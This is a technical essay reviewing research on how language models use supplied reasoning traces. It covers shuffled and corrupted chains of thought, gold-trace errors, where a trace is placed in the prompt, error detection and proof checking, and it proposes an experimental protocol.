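If a model follows an argument step by step, scrambling the steps should make its answers much less accurate. Wang and Wei tested this in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (May 2026), using recent open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One model wrote a rationale for each question. The researchers put that rationale in the prompt of either the same model or a second one, which had to give the final answer. They kept the rationale's words and changed only the order, in three ways.

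With whole sentences shuffled, each sentence stays intact but the order of the argument is lost. With single words shuffled, only the vocabulary remains. In between, the researchers cut the text into blocks of a few words and shuffled the blocks. In blocks of three words, the trace for the museum question might become:

> closes two hours / 45 minutes before / a public holiday, / Last entry is / that. / early, at 15:00. / 6 May is / so the museum

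The table shows results for one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and MATH-Hard, where the model has to produce its own answer. The MMLU-Pro scores cover 1,500 questions.

| Rationale supplied | MMLU-Pro | Share of full gain | MATH-Hard | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | – | 11.8% | – |
| Words shuffled | 69.6% | 57% | 36.8% | 41% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% | 83% | 57.3% | 75% |
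| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 98% | 70.8% | 98% |
| Intact | 84.2% | 100% | 72.3% | 100% |

The order of the trace's sentences made almost no difference, and shuffling its words still preserved more than half of the gain on MMLU-Pro. The same pattern appeared in all eight model combinations and on all five benchmarks, though its strength varied. With another pair of models, shuffled words preserved only 30% of the gain on MATH-Hard, where a number often means little without the quantity or operation next to it.

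Wang and Wei ran several controls to rule out simpler explanations.

- They removed every sentence that declared the answer, which took out 3% to 11% of the words. Accuracy barely changed. The largest drop was about half a point, on the logic benchmark LogiQA.
- They cut off longer and longer portions from the end. Accuracy fell gradually, in nearly a straight line, so the useful content was not concentrated in a final summary.
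- They replaced words taken from the correct option with words from a wrong one. This lowered the score, but the model chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time.
- They supplied Wikipedia passages of similar topic and length instead of the rationale. These produced almost no gain.
- They shuffled the question instead of the rationale. The model then needed much longer intact blocks, so it does not tolerate shuffling in every kind of text.

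They conclude that most of the benefit comes from a rationale's words and short groups of neighbouring words, not from the progression of the argument. They call this local co-occurrence activation. As further evidence, they ran a model on a rationale with its words shuffled and replaced some of its internal activations with those from the three-word version. Replacing activations in layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference between the two versions, while replacing them in later layers had much less effect. So the model seems to combine neighbouring words early in its processing. This doesn't rule out later layers assembling the pieces into an argument.

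We think the results rule out copying an explicit answer as the main source of the gain on these benchmarks, but they don't show that the models fail to reason from the rationale. Shuffling a trace changes the order of the argument but keeps its content. Most people could still work out from the scrambled museum trace that the last entry is at 14:15, because it gives the closing time and the 45 minutes. They would still be reasoning, though with less left to work out. Sentence order may matter little because a reader who has every premise and intermediate result can put them back in order.

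A rationale can also reveal the answer without stating it. On a multiple-choice question, it may reject the options one by one, and its words could still favour the right option after shuffling. The options remain in the prompt, so the model only has to recognise the right one. This may be why shuffled words did relatively better on MMLU-Pro than on MATH-Hard.

The experiment also doesn't quite test gold traces, because models wrote the rationales and nobody certified them as correct. Some of the errors with the intact text probably come from wrong rationales. Shuffling might cause more errors with a carefully written gold trace that states each step only once.

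The findings fit the earlier results with random words from a solution and with faulty e-SNLI explanations. In both cases, the reader also got useful information from a text that was not a sound argument.

### Cutting short or corrupting the model's own reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's answer depends on reasoning it wrote itself. They used a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four probably didn't influence it.

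The table shows how often cutting the reasoning short changed the answer, averaged over the cutting points, and how much reasoning before answering improved accuracy.

| Benchmark | Answers changed by cutting | Gain from reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 1.0 point |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 3.8 points |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | −4.7 points |
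| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 0.8 points |

The model depended on its reasoning more on LogiQA than on any other benchmark except AQuA, yet the reasoning barely raised its score. It must have followed its reasoning to wrong answers about as often as to right ones. A gain in score is therefore a poor measure of how much a model uses a text.

In another test, the researchers introduced a mistake into one sentence of the trace and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model relied on the altered step even though the original numbers were still in the question.

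Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no higher accuracy than leaving it out, so extra text alone does not explain the benefit of reasoning. On most of the tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because a stronger model can more often answer correctly without reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also reworded the reasoning to see whether the exact phrasing mattered, and accuracy stayed about the same. They reworded only the opening and let the model write the rest, because the last steps almost always state the answer and the model could have copied it from a fully reworded text.

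Newer reasoning models respond differently to corruption. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems that all nine had solved. They interrupted each model's own correct reasoning at one of five points and inserted, for example, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph. The model then continued from the altered text eight separate times. In most conditions, all but the smallest model nearly always recovered.

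One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is written in front of it. The answer is 64, because 9 × 64 − 12 = 564. The researchers inserted a made-up rule that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than that number with a 5 in front. The model wrote that this was not quite right, returned to the question and set up the correct equation.

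A model's answer can therefore stay the same for two reasons. GPT-3.5 gave the right sum after corrupted working because it wasn't using the working, while the reasoning models gave the right answer after a false step because they had read the step and rejected it. The final scores don't show which reason applies, but the text the model writes after the interruption often does.

Paraphrasing was the most consistently harmful of the seven changes, though it was one of the mildest. When another model reworded the reasoning without changing its content, accuracy fell more than after a false statement. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". Normally about 15% of sentences express doubt, but after a paraphrase only about 8% of the model's next sentences did, and three of the models wrote about 60% less. Lanham and colleagues had found no harm from rewording,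 but their model wrote only about four sentences per question and probably rarely checked its work. The style of a supplied text can affect how carefully a reasoning model works, even when the content stays the same.

Recovery also depended much more on which model continued the text than on which had written the opening. After an interruption 30% of the way through, the reasoning model QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued a 1.5-billion-parameter model's text. The small model recovered on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's text, hardly more than with its own (65.3%). However, the test used only problems that both models could already solve.

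### Worked examples with invalid reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) corrupted the worked examples in few-shot prompts, rather than a reasoning trace for the question being asked. They tested OpenAI's InstructGPT on 800 GSM8K problems.

In one example, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates and together eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, leaving 39. The invalid one starts with the difference of 10 between the sisters' chocolates, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

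| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Valid steps, scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0% |

The examples with invalid reasoning kept almost three-quarters of the gain. When the model solved a new problem correctly, its reasoning was nearly always sound, so it had not learned the faulty logic. The researchers conclude that the model could already reason and that the examples mainly showed it what form to write in.

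This seems to conflict with Wang and Wei's results, because scrambling the order was very harmful here. The results probably differ because the model has a different task. After a worked example, it writes its own reasoning and tends to imitate the example's pattern. The researchers inspected 20 outputs after one kind of scrambling, and in 14 of them the reasoning was out of order too. In Wang and Wei's experiment, the model only has to read the text and answer.

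This result is a reason to compare gold traces with invalid ones. A researcher who had tested only valid examples would have credited the whole 33-point gain to correct reasoning, even though invalid examples produced 24 points of it. We can't assume the same proportion for gold traces, because a false argument about the actual question may mislead the model rather than just show it a format.

### What a gain shows about the argument

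Three models could improve equally on the museum question and others like it when given gold traces that end with the answer, yet use those traces differently. One might copy "14:15" from the last line. Another might pick out "15:00" and "45 minutes before" and subtract, without considering why the museum closes at 15:00. The third might follow the whole argument from the holiday to the last entry. The gain shows that the traces contained something each model could use and had not produced itself, but not what that was.

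Removing the final answer would expose the first model, but not the second. A researcher could distinguish the second from the third by changing an early step and leaving the later ones alone. If the trace had the museum closing three hours early on holidays but still gave 15:00 as the closing time, the second model would answer 14:15 without detecting the inconsistency. The third should detect it, but might still answer 14:15 after checking the notice, so the researcher would have to read its reasoning as well as its answer.

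A model can also follow an argument without judging whether it is right. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 100% when given correct working and 1.8% after Bao and colleagues changed the numbers in its own working. Its answers clearly depended on the text in both cases, but it didn't check the text against the question. The reasoning models that rejected a false step did check. Gold traces can't be used to distinguish models that check from models that don't, because a gold trace contains no errors to reject.

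## Which trace should be supplied, and how should the experiment be run?

A gold trace may come from the author of a puzzle, a hired expert or another model. Traces from each source have their own gaps, which can change the score.

| Kind of trace | Usual evidence that it is correct | How it can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle author's explanation | The author invented the problem | Skips steps that people find obvious, and often gives away the answer |
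| Expert annotator's derivation | A second expert reviewed it | Assumes specialist background, and varies in style |
| Stronger model's trace | Its final answer matches the key | Long, with dead ends, and may reach the right answer by luck |
| Cleaned summary | It agrees with the original trace | Omits the search for an approach, and sometimes a necessary step |
| Formal proof | A program checked every step | Uses unfamiliar notation, and may prove something slightly different from the question |

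A stronger model can write traces cheaply, but only for questions it can solve. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, van Adrichem and colleagues sampled solutions from a frontier model and kept those that reached the accepted answer. They also excluded questions with images or answer options, which left 176. A set like this can't show how models use correct reasoning on questions that no model can solve yet.

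Formal proofs, written in a language such as Lean, are the only kind of trace in which a computer checks each step. But someone first has to translate the question into that language, and the translation may be wrong. A model given a formal proof could also score low because it has trouble reading the notation rather than following the argument.

### Who wrote the trace

Correct human solutions can help a model very little. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the first 80% of a human solution to each of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The model solved 70.8% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts with this help, and 68.6% in 64 attempts without it.

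The model solved 5.9% of the problems only with the partial solution and 3.6% only without it, or about 259 gains and 160 losses. McNemar's test gives χ² of about 23, so the benefit is real but small. The model failed to solve about a quarter of the problems either way. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model could not interpret solutions that rely on advanced tools, and that their automatic grader rejected some correct proofs.

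The prompt may have contributed too. It told the model that it must solve the problem by itself and "may follow the ideas in the hint". The researchers noticed that the model almost always worked out its own reasoning, even when given the full solution. A different instruction might have produced a larger gain from the same text.

Whether a human or a model wrote the trace can also affect the diagnosis. For *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected a human and a model solution to each of 4,895 competition problems and extracted short strategy hints from both. The human solutions relied more on structure, such as symmetry or an extra line in a diagram, while the model solutions relied more on algebra and coordinates.

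Hints from human solutions helped Qwen3-14B most in geometry and combinatorics, while hints from model solutions sometimes lowered its score. Human hints mainly reduced failures to find the structure of a problem, and model hints mainly reduced algebra mistakes. A researcher who used only human traces might therefore conclude that the model lacks insight, while one who used only model traces might conclude that it makes careless errors. The overall difference was small, though. Qwen3-14B scored 67.4% without hints, 69.4% with human hints and 68.2% with model hints. These hints were brief, so the difference between full traces could be larger or smaller.

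Different models can also get different results from the same text. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) placed one model's reasoning inside another model's thinking, after a third model had removed any explicit statement of the answer. The table shows accuracy on 100 medical calculations.

| Author of the reasoning | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B |
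|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (thinking left empty) | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14% | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B | 34% | 37% | 39% | 38% |

Given GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, OpenThinker did as well as GPT-OSS-20B itself, but Nemotron did much worse. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of up to five points, so smaller differences may be noise.

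Nobody had certified these traces as correct, and the models followed bad reasoning as well as good. GPT-OSS-20B scored 21 points lower with Nemotron's reasoning than with an empty thinking section. Giving the models the same explanation raised their agreement from 25% to 66%, but some of that agreement was on wrong answers, so agreement between models is not evidence that a trace is correct.

### Readable traces and useful traces

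In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found that the traces that were clearest to people were not the most useful for training. They trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of these, explanations written afterwards, or correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

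The raw traces gave the best results for three of the four models, and the program's traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. A hundred people, 25 for each kind of trace, rated how easy the traces were to understand on a five-point scale. The raw traces scored about 3.5 and the program's traces about 4.6.

This doesn't tell us which trace to put in a prompt. A model trained on R1's traces learns to write long, exploratory reasoning, whereas a model given a gold trace only has to read it. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) also points out that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem, and that their styles vary more than models' do. Both differences could matter more when a model has to imitate the text than when it only has to read it.

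The 15 participants in Pal and colleagues' study rated GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning as clearly harder to follow than DAPO-Qwen-32B's. Yet the five models tested averaged about the same score with either model's reasoning (39% and 38%). This is some evidence that human ratings are a poor way to predict how much a trace will help, though they are useful for finding unclear steps.

### When the gold trace is wrong

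Reference solutions can contain many errors. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) used experts and models to audit all 2,500 HLE questions. It accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Among the other 1,832 questions, the reference solution was invalid for 65.9% of those in mathematics, 66.4% in biology and medicine, and 70.3% in chemistry. The rates for the whole benchmark are lower because these figures exclude the 668 accepted questions.

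Checking only the final answer would have missed many of these errors. In mathematics, reviewers judged the answer invalid for only 36.8% of the same questions, so at least 29% had an invalid solution but an answer that reviewers had not judged invalid. Benchmark scores depend only on the question and the answer, so a bad solution can go unnoticed until someone uses it as a gold trace.

A solution can be "invalid" in different ways. In mathematics and biology, the most common defect in the solutions that were corrected was missing information, which leaves the model with more work. Other solutions contained false claims. For example, one question asked how often words are accepted when one model proposes them and an identical model accepts or rejects them. The solution said the acceptance rate would be below 1 because of tiny differences in how the hardware calculates, but in theory it is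 exactly 1.

Program-generated references can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax benchmark whose answer program left out a rule that one amount can't fall below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers (9%).

To see what an error rate of this size does to a gold-trace score, let *e* be the share of wrong traces, *a* the model's accuracy with correct traces and *b* its accuracy with wrong ones. Then

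*Gold* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*.

Suppose 10% of the traces are wrong but the answer key is right. A model that follows every trace perfectly (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) scores 90%, and all of its residual error comes from the wrong traces. A more realistic model might have *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.30, which gives 88.5%. Of its 11.5 points of residual error, 7 come from wrong traces and 4.5 from failures with correct ones.

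The 88.5% alone doesn't determine *a*, which could be anywhere from 87.2%, if the model succeeds with every wrong trace, to 98.3%, if it fails with every wrong trace. The residual error with correct traces is therefore between 1.7% and 12.8%.

If the answer key contains the same mistakes as the traces, the effect reverses. The model that follows every trace now scores 100%, while a model that corrects the mistakes scores 90%. Subtracting a fixed allowance for bad traces can't fix this, because the size and direction of the error depend on the model.

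Models sometimes follow wrong references. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested models as graders of students' physics answers. GPT-5.2's average marking error fell from 13.1% to 8.3% of the available marks when it was given the official solution, but rose to 38.1% when it was given a deliberately false one. The graders gave some correct answers almost no marks because those answers differed from the false solution.

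### Questions with several valid solutions

Suppose one task in the museum benchmark is to name a day in May when a visitor can still enter at 16:00. Any ordinary day is correct, but the answer key might list only 7 May. A model that answers "8 May" would then be marked wrong. Giving it a gold trace about 7 May would raise its score without improving its reasoning.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) measured how much a valid earlier answer left in the conversation influences an OLMo model when it is asked to solve the same problem again. When the earlier answer was the model's usual one, the model gave it 15.1 percentage points more often than in a fresh conversation. The increase was 33.0 points when the earlier answer was less usual but equally valid. The scoring program should therefore accept every valid answer, as the Tower of Hanoi program did.

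Other questions have one answer but several ways to reach it. A model that handles coordinates well may fail when given a geometric proof, which wouldn't show that it can't follow correct arguments in general. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten reference solutions per problem, one in each run. Averaging over several traces makes the result depend less on one author's choice of method. Picking the best trace for each question after the runs would inflate the score, since some successes are luck.

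### Where to put the trace

A researcher can put the trace in the user's message or at the start of the model's own thinking, where the model continues it as if it had written it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these placements in a small case study, using a hint to leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list. The model treated the hint as the user's request when it was in the user's message, and as its own decision when it was in the thinking section.

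Their main experiment shows that inserted thinking can strongly affect a model's answers. Across 50 requests for lists with an expected item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, three open reasoning models included that item over 99% of the time. After the researchers inserted a reason to avoid it into the models' thinking, it appeared in 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the reason. These requests have no single correct answer, so inserted text may have less effect when it contradicts a fact.

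Placement can also change how well a model uses harmless text. *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) found that the same prompt text worked better just after the marker that opens a model's thinking than just before it. Putting it before the marker was sometimes worse than leaving it out. But *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some models can tell when someone else wrote part of their turn, and are more likely to notice when the style doesn't match.

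Moving a trace from the user's message into the thinking section changes both who appears to be speaking and how close the text is to the answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) separates these effects for misleading advice by placing the same paragraph at the end of the system message (the developer's instructions), at the top of the user's message, or after the answer options. The first two positions are next to each other, so a difference between their results comes from who appears to be speaking. A difference between the last two comes from position.

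A single stylistic word can change a model's accuracy. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It scored 38% on a set of mathematics problems. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of its answer raised the score to about 70%, while inserting it later lowered the score to between 23% and 30%. A gold trace that begins with "Okay" could therefore help such a model for reasons unrelated to the trace's reasoning. Testing for this requires comparing the trace with another text in the same style, inserted at the same place.

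### A protocol for 500 questions

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions like the museum one, and a reasoning model answers half of them correctly. A researcher wants to know why it fails on the rest.

The researcher obtains two traces for each question, one from a human expert and one from a stronger model. If the stronger model can't solve a question, a second expert writes the trace, so that hard questions stay in the test. Two reviewers who wrote neither trace check every step and list all acceptable answers. The researcher then prepares ten conditions, placing any added text after the question in the user's message.

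| Condition | Text added |
|---|---|
| 1. Question alone | None |
| 2. Unrelated trace | A trace for another question, by the same author and of similar length |
| 3. Quoted facts | The relevant sentences from the documents |
| 4. Explained facts | The same sentences, with their meaning spelled out |
| 5. Explained facts and method | Condition 4 plus a plan |
| 6. Method alone | The plan without the facts |
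| 7. Gold trace, answer removed | The whole argument up to the final step |
| 8. Shuffled trace | Condition 7 with its sentences in random order |
| 9. Gold trace with answer | The whole argument and the answer |
| 10. Wrong trace | Condition 7 with an early mistake carried through the later steps |

The explained facts should be about as long as the gold trace. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, a summary of the necessary facts helped almost as much as a reasoning trace of the same length. On MuSiQue, a similar benchmark, the summary helped slightly more than the trace. Without the explained-facts condition, a researcher might attribute a gain to the argument when it came from the facts.

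The model answers each question eight times under each condition and can reason before it answers. In conditions that use a trace, four runs use the expert's trace and four use the other trace. The researcher also runs each question alone another eight times, only to identify hard questions. The baseline for those questions comes from separate runs, so that regression to the mean is not mistaken for a gain. The total is 44,000 responses (88 runs × 500 questions). If the model supports it, repeating conditions 2 and 7 inside its thinking section adds 8,000.

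For each question, the researcher subtracts the solve rate under one condition from the rate under another, then averages the differences. If the differences across 500 questions have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average is 0.4 / √500, or 1.8 points. An average difference of less than about 3.5 points would be too small to interpret. The researcher should choose the main comparisons before seeing the results.

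The next table gives invented scores for five models, each with one dominant weakness. Real models will usually show a mixture.

| Condition | Retrieval | Comprehension | Inference | Execution | Stating the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Unrelated trace | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Quoted facts | **80%** | 52% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Explained facts | 82% | **80%** | 54% | 52% | 51% |
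| Explained facts and method | 84% | 83% | **80%** | 54% | 51% |
| Gold trace, answer removed | 88% | 87% | 86% | **85%** | 53% |
| Gold trace with answer | 97% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 60% |

The largest rise, in bold, suggests the diagnosis. The last model has no such rise and fails on 40% of questions even when the answer is in its prompt. The researcher should read its replies to find out whether it misreads instructions or gives correct answers in a form that the scoring program rejects. The method-alone condition shows whether the method helps much more with the facts than without them. If it does, they should report both figures.

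The other comparison texts can change the diagnosis. If the unrelated trace raises the score to 56%, six points of any gain may come from style or length. If the score rises only when the trace includes the answer, the model is probably copying. If the shuffled trace works as well as the intact one, sentence order doesn't matter, though the model may still be reasoning from the content.

The wrong trace shows whether the model checks what it reads. If the score fell from 50% to 10%, that would mean the model usually follows the trace even when it could have found the right answer on its own. If the score stays at 50% with the wrong trace but rises to 85% with the gold trace, the model is using good reasoning and rejecting bad reasoning.

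The researcher should publish the number of correct answers out of eight for every question, condition and trace author, along with the traces. Others can then count gains and losses, or remove questions that later turn out to be faulty.

Finally, reviewers re-examine every question that the model usually fails with the gold trace, along with a random sample of those it usually gets right. Checking only the failures would bias the score upwards, because it would correct the mistakes that count against the model but not those in its favour. For example, only the random sample could reveal a case where the model followed a wrong trace to the same wrong answer as the key.

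## Is following a correct argument the same ability as finding one?

A gold-trace experiment mainly measures how well a model follows an argument, which is a different task from finding one. People often take the result as showing whether a model can reason, but this treats reasoning as a single ability. They conclude that a model that succeeds with the trace can reason and lacked only a starting point, and that a model that fails even with the trace can't reason.

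On the museum question, a model finds the argument if it works out 14:15 from the notice and the calendar by itself. It follows the argument if it reaches 14:15 when given a trace with the earlier steps. It checks the argument if it can tell a correct trace from one in which the museum closes three hours early.

Finding an argument is harder than following one mainly because the model has to choose each step. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and at each one the model has three plausible ways to continue, only one of which works. A model that chose at random would find the argument once in 59,049 attempts (3¹⁰), and giving it the first step would only improve its chances to one in 19,683. The same model might still score 100% when given the full trace, so a perfect score there doesn't show that it lacked only a starting point.

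### Finding a mistake and repairing it

In 2023, models were poor at checking even very simple arguments. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. In one trace, the model drops the word "hypochlorite" from its list at the fourth step. For four of the tasks, annotators without special expertise marked the first mistake in the traces, and they almost always agreed.

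Five models then had to name the first faulty step or say there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.9% of the time.

To test correction separately, the researchers kept PaLM 2's steps before the marked mistake, had the model replace the mistaken step with a different one, and let it finish. For comparison, they restarted it from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
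|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Telling PaLM 2 where the mistake was helped on every task, so finding the mistake was an obstacle. But PaLM 2 still failed to correct more than half of its wrong answers, so "can correct them" overstates the result. The 52.9% score for locating mistakes is GPT-4's, although PaLM 2 made the corrections. PaLM 2 located mistakes correctly at most 24.7% of the time.

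This is also a partial-trace experiment, because the steps before the first mistake are correct. PaLM 2 could sometimes continue successfully from those steps, but it could rarely find the first mistake.

### Checking with the correct solution at hand

A teacher with a reference solution can compare a student's work with it instead of solving the problem again. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether this helps language models. Six models had to name the first wrong step in 1,002 attempts at school word problems and 2,077 faulty solutions to harder problems. Each model did this without a reference solution, with one, and with an adapted reference, which it had first rewritten to follow the student's method. The table shows results for three of the models.

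| Model | School problems: no reference | Reference | Adapted reference | Harder problems: no reference | Reference | Adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 18.3% | – | – | 9.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

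Even with the reference, GPT-4o missed more than a third of the first mistakes in the school problems and more than half in the harder ones. The task is hard partly because two solutions to the same problem may take different steps. In one example, the reference has three steps and the student's solution has six, and no intermediate values match until the student's fourth step. The checker has to follow both arguments before it can find the student's mistake. Adapting the reference removes some of this work, though it also gives the model an extra round of writing.

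Whether a model had solved a problem itself barely predicted whether it would find the student's mistake. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving mathematics problems. On the school problems, giving it a reference made it worse at finding mistakes. In one case, it copied the student's mistake into its "corrected" version, then added false steps to reach the reference's answer. When it solved the problem alone, it correctly did the step the student had got wrong.

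This is a counterexample to the second conclusion. A model can fail when its prompt contains a correct solution and still be able to find that solution by itself.

### Do models check proofs better than they write them?

Newer models are much better at judging whether a whole proof is right. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection, judged 5,062 proofs that models had written for competition problems. About 43% of the proofs were correct. When two experts judged the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

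On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the experts about whether a proof was correct 89.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.4% and o3 83.1%. Because 36% of the proofs were correct, a judge that rejected all of them would have scored 64%. GPT-5 closed about 70% of the gap between 64% and a perfect score (25.3 of 36 percentage points), and o3 closed about 53%.

Three of the four models tested on their own proofs were worse at judging those than other proofs. The score for o3, for example, fell to 76.9%. One likely reason is that whatever led a model to make a mistake also keeps it from noticing the mistake.

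Dekoninck and colleagues found that giving the judges a correct solution made no significant difference for any of them. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a gain of 4.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter model.

A model's scores for checking steps and for writing them are hard to compare because they measure different things. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions step by step. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the paper presents as a sign that checking tends to be easier. But a model that approved every step would get the same score on both, because it would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly. The higher checking scores therefore show only that the models checked better than they would have by approving everything.

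*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) instead compares models with each other, on 31 problems for which they both wrote proofs and judged existing ones. Across models, skill at writing proofs correlated weakly with overall skill at judging them (rank correlation 0.21) but strongly with the share of invalid proofs rejected (0.78). The first correlation was weak partly because GPT-5.5, a strong writer, also rejected many valid proofs, while some weaker writers accepted too many proofs. Writing proofs and spotting invalid ones may therefore share a skill that can't be seen in an overall judging score, although 31 problems are too few to measure this link precisely.

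Grading is harder than giving a verdict of right or wrong. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) put deliberate errors into solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions for models to grade from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for chance agreement, and that penalises large differences most. Two human experts reached 0.76. None of the 14 models reached 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53.

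*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) also makes an argument that may explain the difference. A grader that doesn't know how to solve a problem can notice a gap in a proof, but can't tell whether the gap is easy to fill or fatal to the approach. Awarding partial credit, such as four points out of seven, therefore requires some of the ability to find a proof.

Smaller models such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B graded better without the reference and marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference and invented content. Scores also depend on the grading procedure, so a low score under one procedure is not a fixed limit on how well a model can check. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement was 0.45 when the researchers took the most common of 16 grades, and 0.63 when they had it argue for each possible grade and then judge those arguments.

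### Written proofs as guides to formal ones

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses a supplied argument to guide a search for proofs of competition problems in Isabelle, a formal language like Lean. A language model, Codex, turns an ordinary written proof, the draft, into a formal sketch that states the main steps without justifying them. An automatic prover then tries to fill the gaps, and a computer checks the result.

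The drafts came from people or from language models, including Google's Minerva, which was trained on mathematical text. The table shows the share of 244 test problems solved.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Automatic prover alone | 20.9% |
| Sketches without a draft | 34.0% |
| Sketches from drafts by Minerva (8 billion parameters) | 35.3% |
| Sketches from drafts by Minerva (540 billion parameters) | 38.9% |
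| Sketches from human proofs | 39.3% |

The system solved only one more problem with human proofs than with drafts from the largest Minerva model. Most of the improvement over the prover alone came from the sketches, since Codex could write useful sketches without a draft. Human proofs added 5.3 points to the score without drafts.

The comparison doesn't show that Minerva's proofs were as good as the human ones. For each problem, Codex sketched one human proof 100 times and 100 different Minerva drafts once each, so if one draft took an unhelpful route, another might not. With 200 sketches per problem, Minerva's drafts led to proofs for 209 of the 488 problems in the test and validation sets, and the human proofs led to 203.

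A draft also did not have to be correct to lead to a valid formal proof. The researchers read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to one and found mistakes in 16, while another five were nonsense that only restated the conclusion. In 13 of these 21 cases, the system had made little use of the draft and the prover had found a proof by itself. In the other eight, Codex had skipped or corrected the faulty steps. Success with a guide therefore does not prove that the system followed it.

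Human proofs could also be harder to use. For one olympiad problem, the system used a Minerva draft to prove that (21*n* + 4)/(14*n* + 3) can never be simplified, but it failed when given the human proof. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people leave gaps too large for an automatic prover to fill.

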